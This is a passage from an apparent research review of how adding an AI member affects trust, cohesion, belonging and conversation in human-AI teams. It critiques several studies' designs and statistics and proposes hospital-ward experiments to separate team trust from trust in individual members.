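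Other measures suggest that the teams did change in some way. Teams stopped to discuss what to do for about 6 seconds per trial with the robot, compared with 1 second with the human navigator. Spenceley and Mehta also report that the two people's brain activity was more synchronized with the robot, which they take as evidence that such teams work differently. This evidence is weaker than the difference in discussion time. At one electrode, for example, average synchrony rose only from .373 to .382. If the researchers tested all 32 electrodes in each of four frequency bands and overall, they made 160 comparisons. About eight of those would pass the usual significance test by chance, and six did.

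To tell the readings apart, a researcher needs to change something about the team without changing its members. On the ward, nurses could work simulated shifts in which either the treatment system makes more mistakes or the schedule prevents them from talking at handover.

| What the researcher changes | If team trust is a separate attitude | If it averages trust in the members | If the questions are insensitive |
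|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment system makes more mistakes | Depends on whether colleagues catch them | Falls by part of the drop in trust in the system | Barely moves |
| The nurses can't talk at handover | Falls, even if trust in each member holds | Barely moves if trust in each member holds | Barely moves |

The researcher would also have to ask about trust in each colleague, because a missed handover could make Ana trust Ben less. If team trust still fell after accounting for such changes, that would be good evidence that it is a separate attitude.

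### Belonging and conversation when an AI joins

An AI member may affect some of a team's other shared states more clearly than it affects trust. *Unveiling Team Emergent States in the Age of Human-AI Teaming* describes an experiment in which 67 pairs of people worked together for 20 minutes, then for another 20 with a third member, either a person or an AI. This is a good design because the researchers could see what each pair was like before the third member joined.

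According to RC Trust (2026), a German research center describing what appears to be the same experiment, members of teams with an AI felt less connected (lower cohesion) and identified less with the team, but felt just as safe speaking up (psychological safety). A single rating of "team climate" would have hidden this difference.

The lower identification may reflect how participants felt about the AI rather than about each other, because they identified less with the AI than with their human teammates, and questions about the whole team include the AI. The effect is also inconsistent across experiments. Georganta and Ulfert found lower identification when the developer was supposedly an AI in teams of two (4.66 compared with 5.23 on a seven-point scale) but not in teams of three (5.30 compared with 5.28).

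*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, published by Nixon and colleagues in July 2026, examined how teams converse. The consultant Scott Graffius (2026) describes the method in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*. Sixteen teams of two students and an AI, which ran on the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and seventeen teams of three students discussed a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue by text for 18 minutes. The AI talked the most but added the least new information. Students in teams with an AI responded less to one another and reported lower belonging and status than students in all-student teams. The more the AI dominated, the less valued they felt.

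Graffius points out that the teams with an AI had two people and the others had three. Suppose Ana always divides her replies equally between her two teammates, Ben and Cy. If an AI replaces Cy, only half her replies go to people, although she replies to Ben as often as before. Nixon and colleagues used measures for each student to reduce this problem, but a comparison of how often particular pairs of people reply to each other would be easier to interpret. The researchers also didn't vary how much the AI talked, so they can't show that its dominance made students feel less valued.

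Other studies disagree about whether AI members reduce talk among people. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), participants in mixed discussions directed many of their questions and criticisms to the AI members. They valued the other people's contributions more but found the AI easier to talk to. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people talked less when the team included an AI. But *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) found that AI participants reduced the number of unanswered contributions and broadened the ideas that people expressed. The effect probably depends on how the AI behaves, such as whether it asks people questions or keeps giving its own opinion.

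The pattern may differ again in real workplaces. In *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026), software teams with higher AI adoption had less fragmented communication, and AI adoption was not significantly related to how often people coordinated with one another. The study did not assign AI to teams at random, so better-organized teams may have adopted more of it.

The strongest case for measuring the team separately comes from studies where its members' interaction changed regardless of what they thought of the AI. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomized experiments in which exposure to an AI changed how people interacted with one another, including their shared language and social cohesion. An earlier version of the work, *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* (2024), reports that teams took up the AI's language even when they did not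 trust it. A questionnaire about trust in the AI would have missed that influence, and one about trust in the team might have missed it too, because people may not notice that they have borrowed a word.

*Out of sync* (2026) followed groups that worked with an AI agent for five weeks. It reports that groups can rate the agent's helpfulness low while their views of how well the team collaborates improve. A separate team measure should detect this kind of divergence, which took repeated sessions to appear. However, groups often work together more smoothly after five weeks even without an AI, and views of collaboration are not the same as trust.

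The teaming scale by Attig and colleagues also gives some support for measuring team trust on its own. Answers about the team, the AI partner and the person's own part formed separate groups, so people can distinguish the team from the partner when the questions make the distinction clear. But the scale doesn't measure trust, and questions about trust may not divide in the same way.

### Whether team trust predicts performance

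There is strong evidence that trust goes with better performance in teams of people. *Trust and Team Performance* (De Jong, Dirks and Gillespie, 2016) combined 112 studies of 7,763 teams and found a correlation of .30 after correcting for measurement error. With a correlation of that size, about 60% of the more trusting half of teams would also be in the better-performing half, compared with 40% of the less trusting half. The relationship held after controlling for trust in the team's leader and past performance, and it was stronger in teams whose members depended heavily on one another.

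No comparable analysis appears to exist for human-AI teams. Xiao, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Designing AI for team ideation*, write that researchers did not yet know whether an AI's design affects a team's performance through team states, as research on human teams would suggest. Combining the existing studies would also be difficult, because an average across different kinds of team would describe none of them well. Hughes and Habli sorted the papers in their review into five kinds, including teams where the AI is an assistant and teams where all members are equals.

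The few results so far are weak. In Georganta and Ulfert's experiments, team trust correlated .10 with performance in teams of two and .06 in teams of three, neither significantly. In the teams of two, cognitive trust in the teammate correlated slightly more strongly with performance (.18). But with team averages as unreliable as those in the second experiment, a true correlation of .30 would have appeared as about .13 on average. Spenceley and Mehta found that team trust did not predict how many victims a team rescued. They didn't test whether trust in the navigator predicted it, so their study can't show which is the better predictor.

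Even if team trust matters as much in human-AI teams, it would take large studies to show that it predicts performance beyond what trust in individual members already predicts. If each kind of trust correlated .30 with performance, for example, measuring both would add less the more closely the two were related.

| Correlation between the two kinds of trust | Variation in performance explained by trust in members | Explained by both | Teams needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gain |
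|---|---|---|---|
| .82 | 9.0% | 9.9% | About 800 |
| .42 | 9.0% | 12.7% | About 190 |

No experiment described here had anywhere near 800 teams. A researcher with 50 wards would do better to choose an outcome that team trust is most likely to affect. Shi and colleagues note that a person working with an AI can outperform either one alone, and that this isn't evidence that several people combined their knowledge. On the ward, the number of correct treatments may depend mostly on how good the system is, while the number of mistakes that one nurse caught after another had missed them depends more directly on how the nurses work together.

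### What studies with a person posing as an AI can show

Georganta and Ulfert's experiments and the search-and-rescue study both used a person in place of a machine, a method called Wizard of Oz. Georganta and Ulfert chose it because AI systems at the time could not hold a natural conversation. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) finds that earlier work on AI teammates relied overwhelmingly on this method, chatbots with a single user, or video game bots. It warns that such artificial settings limit what researchers can learn about real work.

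Having a person play the AI has an advantage, because the supposed AI and the human teammate behave alike, so a difference in trust must come from what people believe and how they act on it. That effect could well persist with current systems, although its size may have changed. Most of Georganta and Ulfert's participants had never worked with an AI teammate and may have imagined very different things, whereas someone who uses a chatbot every day has firmer expectations. Some participants may also have seen through the deception. Georganta and Ulfert excluded people who couldn't remember whether their team included an AI, but this doesn't show that the others believed the AI was real. Spenceley and Mehta acknowledge that some of their participants may have guessed a person was controlling the robot.

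The method can't show how people respond to the way a real AI behaves. A person typing in a chat window works at human speed and has much the same common sense as their teammates, whereas the AI in Nixon and colleagues' study flooded the conversation with messages that added little. Current systems may also make mistakes or know things that no human colleague would. Either could change how much people trust the team, but an experiment designed to make the AI perform exactly like a person leaves both out.

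*The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) put 905 people into teams of three with real AI teammates, without telling them that these teammates were AI. Contrarian AI teammates lowered psychological safety, while supportive ones did not affect it. An AI's behavior can therefore change a team state even when its teammates don't know it is an AI.

A hospital could separate the two influences by combining the designs. In a simulated shift, nurses would receive recommendations from either the real system or a doctor. The researcher would tell half of each group that the source was an AI and half that it was a doctor, and would explain the deception afterwards. If trust in the team fell whenever nurses believed the source was an AI, the hospital could work on how it introduces the system. If trust fell whenever the real system gave the advice, whatever the nurses believed, the hospital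 would have to change the system or how nurses work with it.
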